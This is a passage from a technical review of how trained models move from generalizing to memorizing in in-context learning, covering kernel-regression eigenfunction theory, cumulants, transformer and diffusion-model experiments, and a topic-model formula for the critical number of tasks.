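$$\mathbb E_{z'}\big[K(z,z')\,\phi(z')\big]=\lambda\,\phi(z).$$

The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated on the training data, and together they can represent the target function as $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$, with coefficients $v_i=\mathbb E[y\,\phi_i(z)]$. After $n$ prompts, the learned function is on average

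$$\mathbb E[\hat f]\approx\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}\,v_i\phi_i,\qquad \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}=n .$$

The second equation determines $\zeta$, which falls as $n$ grows. The fraction in front of each $v_i$ is the share of that component the model has learned. At $\zeta=0.01$, the share is 99% for an eigenvalue of 1, one half for an eigenvalue of 0.01 and 1% for an eigenvalue of 0.0001. The shares add up to at most $n$, so the model learns components with large eigenvalues first and needs more data for the rest. The size of a component's coefficient $v_i$ does not affect when the model learns it.

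These formulas are approximations that treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. Turnbull and Simon found that the formulas fail for regression in one dimension and work well in higher dimensions.

### Finding the eigenfunctions

In general, nobody can write down the eigenfunctions of a kernel on complicated data. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, developed an approximation that one can follow by hand for a single Gaussian number $x$ with variance $\gamma$. If the Gaussian kernel is much wider than the data, it is close to a sum of products of powers:

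$$K(x,x')\approx 1+\frac{xx'}{h^2}+\frac{(xx')^2}{2h^4}+\dots$$

Each term is much smaller than the one before, so the constant function has the largest eigenvalue, about 1. The second eigenfunction is $x/\sqrt\gamma$, with eigenvalue $\gamma/h^2$. The third comes from $x^2$, which overlaps with the constant because its average is not zero. Subtracting the overlap and rescaling gives $(x^2/\gamma-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $\gamma^2/h^4$. For $\gamma=1$ and $h^2=10$, the first three eigenvalues are about 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the learner fits a constant, then a line, then a parabola.

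Turnbull and Simon applied the same procedure to whole prompts. They approximated the kernel by one that depends only on the inner product of two prompts,

$$K(z,z')\approx\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(z^\top z')^\ell,$$

and assumed that the coefficients $c_\ell$ fall quickly. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials in the entries of the prompt, in order of increasing degree, after one has removed from each polynomial its overlap with all lower degrees. The overlaps are averages over the training prompts, so the eigenfunctions depend on the pool of tasks.

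They sketched a proof but did not complete it. Instead, they compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with ones computed numerically from 25,600 prompts. The two agreed closely for four kernels and pools of 1 to 256 tasks.

Most of these polynomials are irrelevant to the task. Flipping the sign of the final input $x$ flips the sign of the correct answer. Flipping the signs of both $x_i$ and $y_i$ in one example leaves the answer unchanged, because the example still carries the same information about the hidden task $w$. A useful polynomial must therefore contain the final input once and each example's entries an even number of times, so its total degree is odd. At degree 1, the only candidate is $x$ itself. At degree 3, $x$ can be multiplied by $y_ix_i$, by $y_i^2$ or by a product of two entries of $x_i$, summed over the examples.

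### The memorizing predictor, degree by degree

The training target is the answer for a task from the pool, so the kernel's target function is the memorizing predictor. At degree 1, the coefficient of $x$ is the mean of the seen tasks, $\mu$. At first, the model predicts $\mu^\top x$ regardless of the examples.

At degree 3, the important quantity is the estimate of $w$ that also appears in linear attention,

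$$u=\frac dL\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_ix_i .$$

To find how much weight the model should give it, suppose that the pool has mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and that the targets have no noise. The average of $u$ for a given task is $w$, so $\mathbb E[w^\top u]=\mathbb E\lVert w\rVert^2=d$. Random inputs make $u$ scatter around $w$, which adds $d(d+1)/L$ to its mean square. The multiple $au$ with the smallest squared error has

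$$a=\frac{\mathbb E[w^\top u]}{\mathbb E\lVert u\rVert^2}=\frac{d}{d+d(d+1)/L}=\frac{L}{L+d+1}.$$

With a nonzero mean, the model's prediction up to degree 3 becomes

$$\hat f_3(z)\approx\Big(\mu+\frac{L}{L+d+1}\,(u-\mu)\Big)^{\!\top}x .$$

The degree-3 prediction starts from the average seen task and moves part of the way towards the task that the prompt indicates. It recovers 7/13 (0.54) of the true task for d = 5 and L = 7, and 0.96 for d = 3 and L = 96. It explains the same fraction of the variance in new tasks' targets. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ lowers this fraction slightly by adding $d\sigma^2$ to its denominator.

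Linear attention with unlimited data learns essentially this function. Its two prompt features, $u$ and the average squared target, both give degree-3 components of the memorizing predictor. Linear attention cannot memorize because it has no higher-degree components.

At degree 5, the model can use products of two entries of $u$, and at degree 7, products of three. Each entry of $u$ contributes, on average, one entry of $w$, and the target contributes another. The coefficients therefore depend on averages, over the seen tasks, of products of three entries of $w$ at degree 5 and four at degree 7. Much of each average follows from the mean and covariance and is already accounted for at lower degrees, and the remainder is a *cumulant*.

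The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean, the second is its covariance, and the third measures skewness. The fourth, often called kurtosis, is the average product of four centred entries minus its value for a Gaussian with the same covariance. For a single number with mean zero, it is $\mathbb E[w^4]-3(\mathbb E[w^2])^2$. A pool containing only +1 and −1 has a fourth cumulant of 1 − 3 = −2.

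| Degree in the prompt | How the prediction uses $u$ | New information about the seen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not at all | mean |
| 3 | linearly | covariance |
| 5 | products of two entries | third cumulant |
| 7 | products of three entries | fourth cumulant |

In general, the full cumulant of order $m$ first enters at degree $2m-1$. Certain sums over its entries can enter earlier.

### Why the early part resembles ridge regression

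A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are all zero. The generalizing predictor is the best one for tasks drawn from a Gaussian, so none of its components can depend on higher cumulants.

Turnbull and Simon made this exact by replacing the pool with a Gaussian that has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The memorizing predictor's estimate then becomes

$$\hat w=\big(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\big(X^\top y+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big),$$

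which is ridge regression with the mean and covariance of the pool in place of those of the original distribution. The derivation is the same completion of the square that gives ordinary ridge.

The pool of +1 and −1 from the one-dimensional example has mean 0 and variance 1, so this formula gives exactly ordinary ridge. After four examples, ridge predicts 0.47 and the memorizing predictor predicts 1.00. The pool's third cumulant is zero, so this gap comes entirely from cumulants of order four and above.

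Stopping at degree 3 is a separate approximation from dropping the higher cumulants, because ridge regression contains the inverse of $X^\top X+\sigma^2I$, which is not a polynomial. As with linear attention, the cubic approximation is good only when L is much larger than d.

In shorter prompts, part of the missing accuracy comes from a degree-5 component that corrects for inputs that cover some directions more than others. It uses only one factor of $u$, and ridge has it too. It would add

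$$\frac{(d+1)L}{(L+d+1)(L+d+3)}$$

to the recovered fraction, or 0.22 for d = 5 and L = 7, bringing the total to 0.75. Its eigenvalue is lower than that of the degree-5 component that uses skewness, so a kernel trained on a skewed pool starts to memorize before it finishes learning ridge.

Expanding the ridge formula in powers of the prompt, without using the eigenfunctions, gives the wrong coefficients because the later terms of the expansion overlap with the earlier ones. For d = 2, L = 6 and noise variance 0.5, the expansion gives $\sum y_ix_i$ a weight of 0.29, while the best cubic gives it 0.20.

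### Transience without a second circuit

A pool of four tasks in three dimensions shows the three stages. Let the seen tasks be (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Each prompt has 96 examples, and the noise variance is 0.05. The table gives the squared error in the estimated task vector for one new task and one seen task.

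| Predictor | Average estimate for the new task (2, 1, 1) | Error on the new task | Error on the seen task (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 only | (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Up to degree 3 | (1.92, 0.96, 0.96) | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| All degrees (memorizing) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge | (2, 1, 1) | 0.005 | 0.005 |

As a model moves down the first three rows, it always improves on the seen task, but on the new task it improves greatly and then gets worse. It gets worse because the higher-degree terms, which move its estimate to the nearest corner, are correct for every prompt in the training distribution and wrong for almost all others. This pattern is transience, and it requires only that the model learn low degrees first.

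The table also shows that predictions in the generalizing stage can be rough. The cubic explains about 96% of the variance, but its error is around fifty times that of ridge, which can correct for the particular inputs in each prompt.

Kernel regression fits all its data at once, so in the theory the stages follow one another as the number of prompts $n$ grows. A network that trains on fresh prompts at every step sees more of them over time, so the same order should appear during training. Karkada and colleagues found the same order in networks that learn features. They trained three-layer networks on polynomial targets and measured how long it took to learn each polynomial to a given error. The time scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue that the kernel theory assigns to the polynomial.

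### What a larger pool changes

In this theory, the number of tasks affects the predictor through the statistics of the pool. When a pool of T vectors is drawn from a Gaussian, each entry of its mean, covariance and higher cumulants deviates from the Gaussian value by order $1/\sqrt T$. A larger pool brings the memorizing predictor closer to ridge.

One concerns the covariance. In a direction where the seen tasks have variance $s$, the degree-3 component recovers a fraction

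$$\frac{Ls}{(L+1)s+d(1+\sigma^2)}$$

of the true task. As in linear attention, the model recovers nothing in directions where the seen tasks do not vary, and there is at least one such direction when T is at most d. With somewhat more tasks, it recovers some directions much better than others.

The other effect concerns the higher cumulants, which exist only because the pool is finite. Multiplying the number of tasks by 16 makes them about four times smaller. The table shows both effects for d = 8, L = 16, noise variance 0.25 and input variance 1/8, using the usual large-dimension estimate for the spread of the variances.

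| T | Variance of the pool, from its weakest to its strongest direction | Fraction recovered at degree 3 | Typical entry of a higher cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.12 to 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.42 to 1.8 | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.68 to 1.4 | 0.50 to 0.66 | 0.06 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |

The degree-3 stage is therefore already reasonable at a few multiples of d, the scale at which linear attention begins to generalize. But the memorizing and generalizing predictors coincide only at exponentially large T, because increasingly high-order cumulants must also become negligible.

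In kernel regression, a larger pool of pretraining tasks does not postpone memorization much. How much data a component needs depends on its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues converge as the number of tasks T grows. The memorizing components mainly get smaller, so learning them improves the training loss less and harms performance on new tasks less.

### Experiments with kernels and random features

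Turnbull and Simon first tested the predicted learning curves with kernel regression at d = 5, L = 7, T = 16 and noise variance 0.1. As the number of prompts grew, the error on seen tasks fell steadily, and the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge. The measurements matched the theory closely up to 50,000 prompts, the largest number they could run. The later rise in error on new tasks, to that of the memorizing predictor, is a prediction they calculated for up to $10^{12}$ prompts.

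Two choices made this experiment easier than the general problem. The first was to adjust the inputs in each prompt to cover all directions evenly. With perfectly even inputs, ridge regression is itself a cubic, so the limit of 0.54 for ordinary prompts of this size does not apply. The second was to replace the Gaussian kernel with a version that is linear in the final input and contains only polynomials of odd degree. This version needs less data because it leaves out many functions that cannot help, but it builds in knowledge of the answer. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel and unadjusted inputs, the theory still matched the measured errors for pools of 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks, up to about 25,600 prompts.

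They used random-feature networks to reach the memorizing stage. These are two-layer networks with a frozen random first layer, so training changes only the output weights. Such networks approach kernel regression as the first layer gets wider, and one can train them on a stream of new prompts without storing the prompts.

A network with 8,192 random features was trained on about 3.4 billion prompts, with d = 4, L = 5 and eight tasks. Its error on new tasks dropped below the memorizing predictor's after $10^5$ to $10^6$ prompts and was lowest once the network had learned the degree-3 component. After roughly $10^7$ prompts, the network began to learn the degree-5 component, and its error on new tasks rose back towards the memorizing predictor's. The overlaps between the network's output and one polynomial of each degree also grew in the predicted order. A model with fixed features can therefore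 show transience, so transience does not require competition between circuits.

The number of prompts needed to learn the degree-3 component is hard to predict, but Turnbull and Simon estimate it at about $L^2d^2/2$, or about 600 for d = 5 and L = 7. The kernel has to fit about that many quadratic functions of the prompt first because they have larger eigenvalues, even though they are useless for the task.

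| Experiment | $L^2d^2/2$ | Prompts before the error on new tasks fell clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Random features with exactly solved output weights, d = 4, L = 4, T = 8 | 128 | about 4,000 |
| Random features with gradient descent, d = 4, L = 5, T = 8 | 200 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ |
| Random features with gradient descent, d = 3, L = 96, T = 4 | 41,000 | about $10^6$ |

All three experiments used features modelled on the special kernel without quadratics, so they should have needed less data than an ordinary kernel. The formula is therefore best read as a minimum for ordinary kernels. It counts the functions ahead of the useful one but leaves out the noise from the many other functions that the model partly fits at the same time. Gradient descent adds a delay because it takes many steps to learn components with small eigenvalues.

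### Generalizing from four tasks

The most striking kernel experiment is in the last row of that table. Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on only four tasks in three dimensions. They chose the tasks to have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, so the four vectors must form a regular tetrahedron like the one above. After about a million prompts, the network began to solve new tasks, and became nearly perfect at them. It showed no sign of memorizing by the end of training, after roughly 800 million prompts.

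A pool of four is very far from Gaussian. For the tetrahedron above, the average product of the three coordinates is 1, compared with 0 for a Gaussian, so the third cumulant is large. The network still generalized because it had learned the covariance, which matches the Gaussian's exactly, but not yet the degree-5 terms that use the third cumulant. Long prompts help delay memorization. With L = 96, a prompt has 387 coordinates, so there are a huge number of high-degree polynomials, and the memorizing components have coefficients of order 1/L. Turnbull and Simon say that the same network would eventually memorize with unlimited data. The experimental result comes from a single run.

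The experiment does not show that every set of four tasks is enough. Four random vectors in three dimensions would have a very uneven covariance, so the network would recover some directions of a new task far better than others.

Turnbull and Simon also repeated the sweep over T that Raventós and colleagues had run on transformers. They trained random-feature networks on pools of 1 to 1,024 tasks, with d = 8, L = 15 and noise variance 0.25. Up to about four tasks, the networks' error on new tasks followed the memorizing predictor's. It then fell towards ridge's error until about 64 tasks, but levelled off before reaching it, partly because the prompts were short.

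The resulting curve resembles the one for transformers but measures something different. To save computing time, the researchers stopped each run once its error on new tasks came within 0.01 of the best value predicted for the degree-3 stage. They estimated that the degree-5 terms would need at least a hundred times more prompts. The sweep therefore shows how good the generalizing stage is for each pool. It cannot show which pools would lead a network to memorize with longer training, which is what the threshold of Raventós and colleagues measures.

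### Scaling the fourth cumulant in transformers

Transformers, unlike kernel models, learn features, so Turnbull and Simon tested separately whether transformers memorize through the same statistics. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on the regression problem that Raventós and colleagues had used, with d = 8, L = 16 and noise variance 0.25. Every pool had 256 tasks, mean zero and exactly the same variance in every direction, and the pools differed only in their higher cumulants.

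- The ordinary pool contained 256 random Gaussian vectors, adjusted to have the right mean and covariance. The size of its fourth cumulant (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was between 5.2 and 5.7.
- The reduced pool contained 128 vectors and their negatives. This symmetry makes every odd cumulant zero. Numerical optimization then brought the fourth cumulant from 7.95 down to 2.39, which is 30% of its starting value.
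- The third pool had the same symmetry, and the optimization reduced its fourth cumulant to at most 0.002.

The numbers for the ordinary pool are consistent with entries of order $1/\sqrt T$. The $8^4=4{,}096$ entries, each about 1/16 in size, give a total of about 4. Entries with repeated indices fluctuate more and raise the total.

All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the ordinary pool started to memorize first, those trained on a pool with a reduced fourth cumulant started later, and those trained on a pool with almost no fourth cumulant kept generalizing for all 300,000 training steps. The memorizing predictors for the three kinds of pool had similar errors on new tasks, so differences in what there was to memorize do not explain this order. Even the networks that kept generalizing saw each task in about 75,000 training sequences.

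The cleanest comparison is between the two symmetric pools, because the ordinary pool also has odd cumulants. These allow memorization to start at degree 5, whereas in a symmetric pool the first memorizing component has degree 7. The two symmetric pools also differ in more than the fourth cumulant, because the optimization reduced a measure of the sixth as well. The experiment is still strong evidence that transformers memorize through the pool's higher-order statistics, and that the pool's shape can matter at a fixed T.

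The timing fits the kernel theory less well. In kernel regression, shrinking a component's coefficient does not change when the model learns it, so reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% of its usual size should weaken memorization without delaying it. Weaker memorization might appear to start later if it takes longer to become visible in the error. Transformers may also behave differently because a network that learns features can learn a component faster when it correlates more strongly with the targets. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

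### The same pattern in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from corrupted training images, face the same conflict. The best possible denoiser for a finite training set is a weighted average of the training images, with weights that fall exponentially with squared distance. This is the memorizing predictor with images in place of tasks, and a model that learned it exactly would only reproduce its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that researchers should focus less on why diffusion models fail to memorize and more on what they learn before memorizing.

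Turnbull and Simon's answer for in-context regression is the mean and covariance. There is some evidence for a similar answer in diffusion. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a Gaussian model, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, closely approximates trained networks when the noise is moderate or high.

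In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured both stages in networks trained on small grayscale images of faces. The networks began to generate good new images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorization began after about 300 steps per training image, so the two times coincide at roughly 330 images and the gap between them grows for larger sets. The start of memorization was still proportional to the size of the training set when every step used all the images, which rules out the number of repetitions per image as the explanation.

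Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times from a random-feature model, in which each time is proportional to the inverse of an eigenvalue. One group of eigenvalues does not depend on the size of the training set, and the model generalizes once it has learned the corresponding directions. A second group governs memorization, and its directions take longer to learn as the training set grows. Beyond a certain training set size, the model has too few parameters to memorize at all. In the kernel theory of Turnbull and Simon, by contrast, a larger pool mainly makes the memorizing components smaller.

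### Limits of the kernel account

With unlimited data, kernel regression converges to the memorizing predictor for every finite pool of tasks, so the theory has no sharp T\* at which the outcome of very long training changes. Kernel theory could explain why networks might look like ridge regression for a long time, but it predicts that more data should eventually move them away from it. Raventós and colleagues instead found that, above their threshold, more data moved networks closer to ridge regression. Kernel theory also has no counterpart of the storage limit that Gibson and colleagues estimated for Markov chains, unless the kernel has a finite number of features.

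The account also assumes linear tasks drawn from a Gaussian. For other distributions, the best predictor for new tasks can depend on higher cumulants, so some components the model learns late would be useful rather than harmful. With Laplace-distributed tasks, for example, the true fourth cumulant is not zero, and a model that stopped at the mean and covariance would miss part of the general solution. Turnbull and Simon expect the general solution to lie within the low-degree part of the memorizing one in other kinds of in-context learning too, but they did not try to show this. For the Markov chains of Gibson and colleagues, it would mean that predicting from transition counts is a simple part of recognizing a stored chain, but nobody has derived this.

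## A topic model in which the general solution needs less data

In the kernel models of Turnbull and Simon, a larger pool of tasks weakens memorization but does not postpone it much. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) analyzes a model in which a larger pool does postpone it. To memorize the pool, a learner must estimate a fixed number of values for each task, so the data it needs grows with the pool size T. The number of values it must estimate to learn the general rule does not depend on T. Comparing these two requirements gives a formula for T\* with no measured or fitted constants.

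### Documents with a hidden topic

The training data are documents of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. A topic is a list of V probabilities that sum to one, and Cagnetta and Christensen draw T topics uniformly at random from all such lists. To generate each of the n documents in the corpus, they pick one of the T topics at random and draw L tokens from it independently. The rest of the setup matches the Markov-chain task, so the network predicts each token from the ones before it and is tested for generalization on newly drawn topics.

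Because a topic has no transitions, the order of the tokens carries no information, so a predictor needs only the counts $C_b$, the number of times each token $b$ has appeared among the first $k$ tokens. If $p_t(b)$ is the probability of token $b$ in topic $t$, the memorizing predictor is

$$q(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{v_t}{\sum_s v_s}\,p_t(a),\qquad v_t=\prod_{b}p_t(b)^{C_b}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen call it the specialized predictor, because it stores the T topics and not the n documents. The in-context predictor, or add-one rule, is the single-token generalizing predictor of the Markov-chain task, with V possible tokens instead of ten:

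$$r(a)=\frac{C_a+1}{k+V}.$$

Apart from the normalization, $r$ is linear in the counts, whereas the counts are exponents in $q$.

Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, and a pool of two topics with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). After the prompt A A B, the first topic has weight 0.6² × 0.3 = 0.108 and the second 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.003. The specialized predictor therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, and the in-context predictor gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the document instead comes from a new topic in which B has probability 0.8, the in-context predictor's probability for B approaches 0.8 as the prompt grows, while the specialized predictor's stays at 0.3 because B has probability 0.3 in both stored topics.

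As in the earlier tasks, recognizing a stored task takes a shorter prompt than estimating a new one. A token drawn from the true topic is typically about $e$ times likelier under that topic than under another random topic, so the specialized predictor needs roughly $\log T$ tokens to identify the topic, or about six for 512 topics. The in-context predictor has to estimate $V-1$ probabilities. Once $k$ is much larger than $V$, its cross-entropy loss is about $(V-1)/(2k)$ nats higher than that of a predictor given the topic.

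### How much data it takes to specialize

A network can use the specialized predictor only after it has learned the topics from the corpus, and the topics have T(V − 1) free probabilities in total. To find how much data this takes, Cagnetta and Christensen consider a Bayesian learner that knows V, T and how the topics were drawn, but not the topics themselves. No learner can get a lower loss from the same corpus, averaged over draws of the topics. The Bayesian learner's excess loss is its loss minus that of the specialized predictor, which uses the true topics.

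Let $I_n$ be the information that n documents carry about the topics. Add up the excess loss over the L tokens of one new document. The sum equals the information that this document would add, $I_{n+1}-I_n$, because the only advantage of the specialized predictor is that it already has that information. In a smooth statistical model with $D$ parameters, n documents determine each parameter to within an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and a standard theorem gives

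$$I_n=\frac D2\log n+\text{constant}+\text{a vanishing term}.$$

The increment is $D/(2n)$. With $D=T(V-1)$, the average excess loss per token is

$$\varepsilon(n)\approx\frac{T(V-1)}{2nL}.$$

The excess depends on the corpus only through the number of training tokens per parameter, $x=nL/(TV)$, and is about $1/(2x)$. With 16 tokens per parameter, it is 0.03 nats.

A simpler picture leads to the same formula. Suppose the learner could tell which training documents share the prompt's topic. Its best prediction would then be the add-one rule applied to all tokens from that topic:

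$$\hat p(a)=\frac{M_a+C_a+1}{m+k+V},$$

where $M_a$ counts token $a$ in those documents and $m$, about $nL/T$, is their total length. Replacing $k$ by $m$ in the excess loss of the in-context predictor gives $(V-1)/(2m)=T(V-1)/(2nL)$. For this learner, specialization is the in-context rule with the training documents added to the prompt.

Cagnetta and Christensen take one training token per parameter as the scale at which specialization begins:

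$$n_{\text{spec}}=\frac{TV}{L}.$$

### How much data the in-context rule takes

The in-context rule contains no topics, but a network still has to learn it. Cagnetta and Christensen assume that the learner searches among all rules that multiply the vector of counts by a V × V matrix, add a vector, and rescale the result to sum to one. The add-one rule uses the identity matrix and a vector of ones. This family of rules has $V^2+V-1$ free parameters, because multiplying the matrix and the vector by the same number gives the same rule.

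The $V^2$ arises because nothing in an untrained network links an input token to the same token as an output. The network must learn from the data which entries of the matrix should be large and which should be zero.

Each fitted parameter differs from its best value by a random error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the loss rises quadratically around the minimum. If the family contains the true rule, the average excess loss per document is $1/(2n)$ nats per parameter, whatever the parameters represent. Learning the count matrix therefore adds about $V^2/(2nL)$ nats per token to the loss.

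The network does better than a uniform guess, which gives every token probability $1/V$. Let G be the average reduction in loss per token compared with that guess. Cagnetta and Christensen derive an exact formula for G from the loss of the add-one rule. In documents much longer than the vocabulary, G approaches the difference between the entropy of a uniform distribution and that of a random topic, which is about 0.42 nats for large V. In documents much shorter than the vocabulary, G is only about $0.19\,L/V$, because most tokens are appearing for the first time.

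A learned rule starts to beat the uniform guess when its cost falls below the gain, at

$$n_{\text{icl}}=\frac{V^2}{2LG}.$$

### The critical number of topics and the stability window

The in-context rule comes first if $n_{\text{icl}}<n_{\text{spec}}$. Substituting both formulas and cancelling gives

$$T>T^*=\frac{V}{2G}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen's main example uses V = 32 and L = 128. For these values, their exact loss formula gives G = 0.232 nats, so $T^*=32/(2\times0.232)\approx69$. The in-context rule becomes available at $n_{\text{icl}}=1024/(2\times128\times0.232)\approx17$ documents, or about 2,200 tokens. Specialization starts at $32T/128=T/4$ documents.

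| T | Documents for the in-context rule | Documents for specialization | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 69 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 | 7 |
| 8,192 | 17 | 2,048 | 119 |

With 16 topics, the network has enough data to specialize before it can learn the general rule. With 512 topics and between 17 and 128 documents, it treats seen and new topics alike, and its losses on both fall together. Above 128 documents, the loss on seen topics should fall further and the loss on new topics should rise. The upper end of this range is proportional to the number of topics, T, and the lower end does not depend on T.

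A larger vocabulary raises the threshold. Doubling V to 64 at the same document length lowers G to 0.176, which moves T\* to about 182 and $n_{\text{icl}}$ to 91 documents. For very long documents T\* approaches 1.2V, and for very short ones it is about $2.6\,V^2/L$.

T\* is therefore always somewhat above V, and a geometric argument also gives V as a lower bound on the number of topics needed. The specialized predictor outputs a weighted average of the T stored topics, so its output can vary in at most T − 1 directions, while the output of the add-one rule varies in V − 1. With fewer than V topics, a network that follows the best predictor for its training data therefore cannot also follow the add-one rule. The threshold at T = d in linear attention arises for the same reason.

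### Experiments with one-layer transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with one attention head and one MLP on corpora of many sizes. The models had between 50,000 and three million parameters, and the vocabularies ranged from 32 to 128 tokens. Each result is an average over four runs with different topics, documents and initial weights.

For every combination of V, T, L and n, they searched for the network width, batch size, learning rate and number of passes over the corpus that gave the lowest loss on fresh documents from seen topics. They also stopped each run at the step where this loss was lowest. With these choices, network size and training budget limit the results as little as possible. The selected width grew with T.

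With V = 64 and L = 128, T\* is 182. When trained on 32 topics, the networks matched the specialized predictor on seen topics but did worse than a uniform guess on new ones. When trained on 8,192 topics, their losses on both seen and new topics followed those of the add-one rule at every position in the prompt.

To test the specialization formula, they measured learning curves for twelve combinations of V and T at L = 128. The curves differed when plotted against n but coincided when plotted against $nL/(TV)$, the number of tokens per parameter. For large corpora, the shared curve declined in inverse proportion to this number, as the formula requires. Curves for documents of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, with V = 128 and T = 16, also coincided, so a network needs half as many documents when each is twice as long.

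The loss on new topics also behaved as predicted. It began to fall at a corpus size that did not depend on T, and the curves for different V, T and L coincided once n was divided by $n_{\text{icl}}$. The loss on new topics rose steeply near $n=TV/L$ when Cagnetta and Christensen stopped training by the loss on seen topics, but not when they picked the training step with the lowest loss on new topics. Runs on large corpora therefore passed through a stage of good generalization before they specialized, but a developer would need data from new topics to stop training at that stage. The test used only 16 new topics per run.

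These collapses are good evidence for how the data requirements scale with V, T and L. They are much weaker evidence for the constants, because the curves would coincide just as well if every network needed three times as much data as the formulas give.

Cagnetta and Christensen also compared the networks with classical methods that recover topics from the frequencies of token pairs or triples. By a heuristic estimate, those methods need a number of samples proportional to T². The transformers needed a number proportional to T, so they probably did not find the topics from these frequencies alone.

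Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had already used this data model in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, training transformers on fresh documents at every step. They found that the time until memorization took over grew faster than linearly with T. This does not contradict a window that grows linearly, because they counted training steps for a network of fixed size, while Cagnetta and Christensen counted documents and chose a new network for each corpus. Cagnetta and Christensen do not analyze the training dynamics, so their theory does not convert documents into steps.

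### What the proofs cover

Cagnetta and Christensen prove that each predictor is optimal for its own distribution of topics. They also prove the formula $T(V-1)/(2nL)$ for the Bayesian learner as n goes to infinity with T, V and L fixed. The proof requires documents long enough to determine the topics. For almost every random draw of the topics, three tokens are enough when T is at most V, and five are enough when T is at most $V(V+1)/2$, which is 528 for V = 32.

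The formula for T\* uses this result outside the range where it is proved. At one token per parameter and V = 32, the result would give an excess loss of 0.48 nats over a predictor that knows the topic, but a uniform guess has an excess loss of only 0.41 nats. With 512 topics, a corpus of $n_{\text{spec}}=128$ documents covers about 113 topics on average, so no learner can have specialized to the roughly 399 others. Specialization begins to matter at a scale of roughly $TV/L$, and completing it takes several times more data.

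The two data scales also come from two different learners. The Bayesian learner is given the distribution of topics, so it predicts by the add-one rule even with no training documents and never has to learn the in-context solution. The $V^2/(2nL)$ term comes from a learner that is not given this distribution but is restricted to rules linear in the counts. The proof assumes that this second learner's fit is well behaved, which Cagnetta and Christensen note is not automatic for a transformer. They do not derive both stages from one learner.

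The two scales also come from different tests. The in-context scale is where the extra loss from learning equals the gain over a uniform guess, while the specialization scale is one token per parameter. An alternative test for specialization is when a learned specialized predictor beats the add-one rule on seen topics. For V = 32, L = 128 and T = 512, the add-one rule is about 0.13 nats per token worse than the exact specialized predictor. The excess loss in the specialization formula falls below 0.13 nats at about 490 documents instead of 128. This test lowers T\* from 69 to about 20, which is less than V, where the in-context rule cannot be learned for the geometric reason above. The window is therefore probably wider than the formula predicts, and T\* is reliable only to within a factor of a few.

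The family of count matrices contains the best rule for new topics, which is linear in the counts. But the network trains on seen topics, for which the best rule is exponential in the counts. As in regression, the two rules converge only as T grows, and longer prompts require a larger T. For long documents and moderate T, the linear rule is a useful approximation to the best rule for the seen topics, but the proof of how much data is needed to learn the linear rule covers only the case where it is exact.

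### When the general solution is not simple

The add-one rule is linear because the topics come from a uniform distribution. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes a theorem by the philosopher William Ernest Johnson that shows how special this is.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) states the theorem for rules in which a token's predicted probability depends only on its own count and the sample size. Such rules are optimal only for Dirichlet distributions, which include the uniform distribution.

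Suppose instead that every topic gives equal probability to a random half of the vocabulary and zero to the other half. One occurrence of a token then proves that it belongs to the topic's half, and repeats of that token add no information. The best rule for new topics therefore depends only on which tokens have appeared, not on how often, so it is not linear in the counts. It still contains no stored topics, so the data needed to learn it would still not depend on T. But it would no longer have $V^2$ parameters, so the formula for T\* would change.

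Modular arithmetic is a harder case. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks of the form $z=ax+by \bmod 29$. Each pair (a, b) defines one of 29² = 841 possible tasks, and the prompt gives up to 32 examples of x, y and z. The general solution has to work out a and b from the examples, which amounts to solving equations modulo 29.

Here the networks learned in the reverse order. They first learned to solve the tasks in the pool and later, if the pool was large enough, developed a general solution, which He and colleagues describe as a combination of the solved tasks. A six-layer network solved new tasks only when the pool had at least 256 tasks. At 256 tasks, its accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell during training. Four-layer and two-layer networks did not show this pattern.

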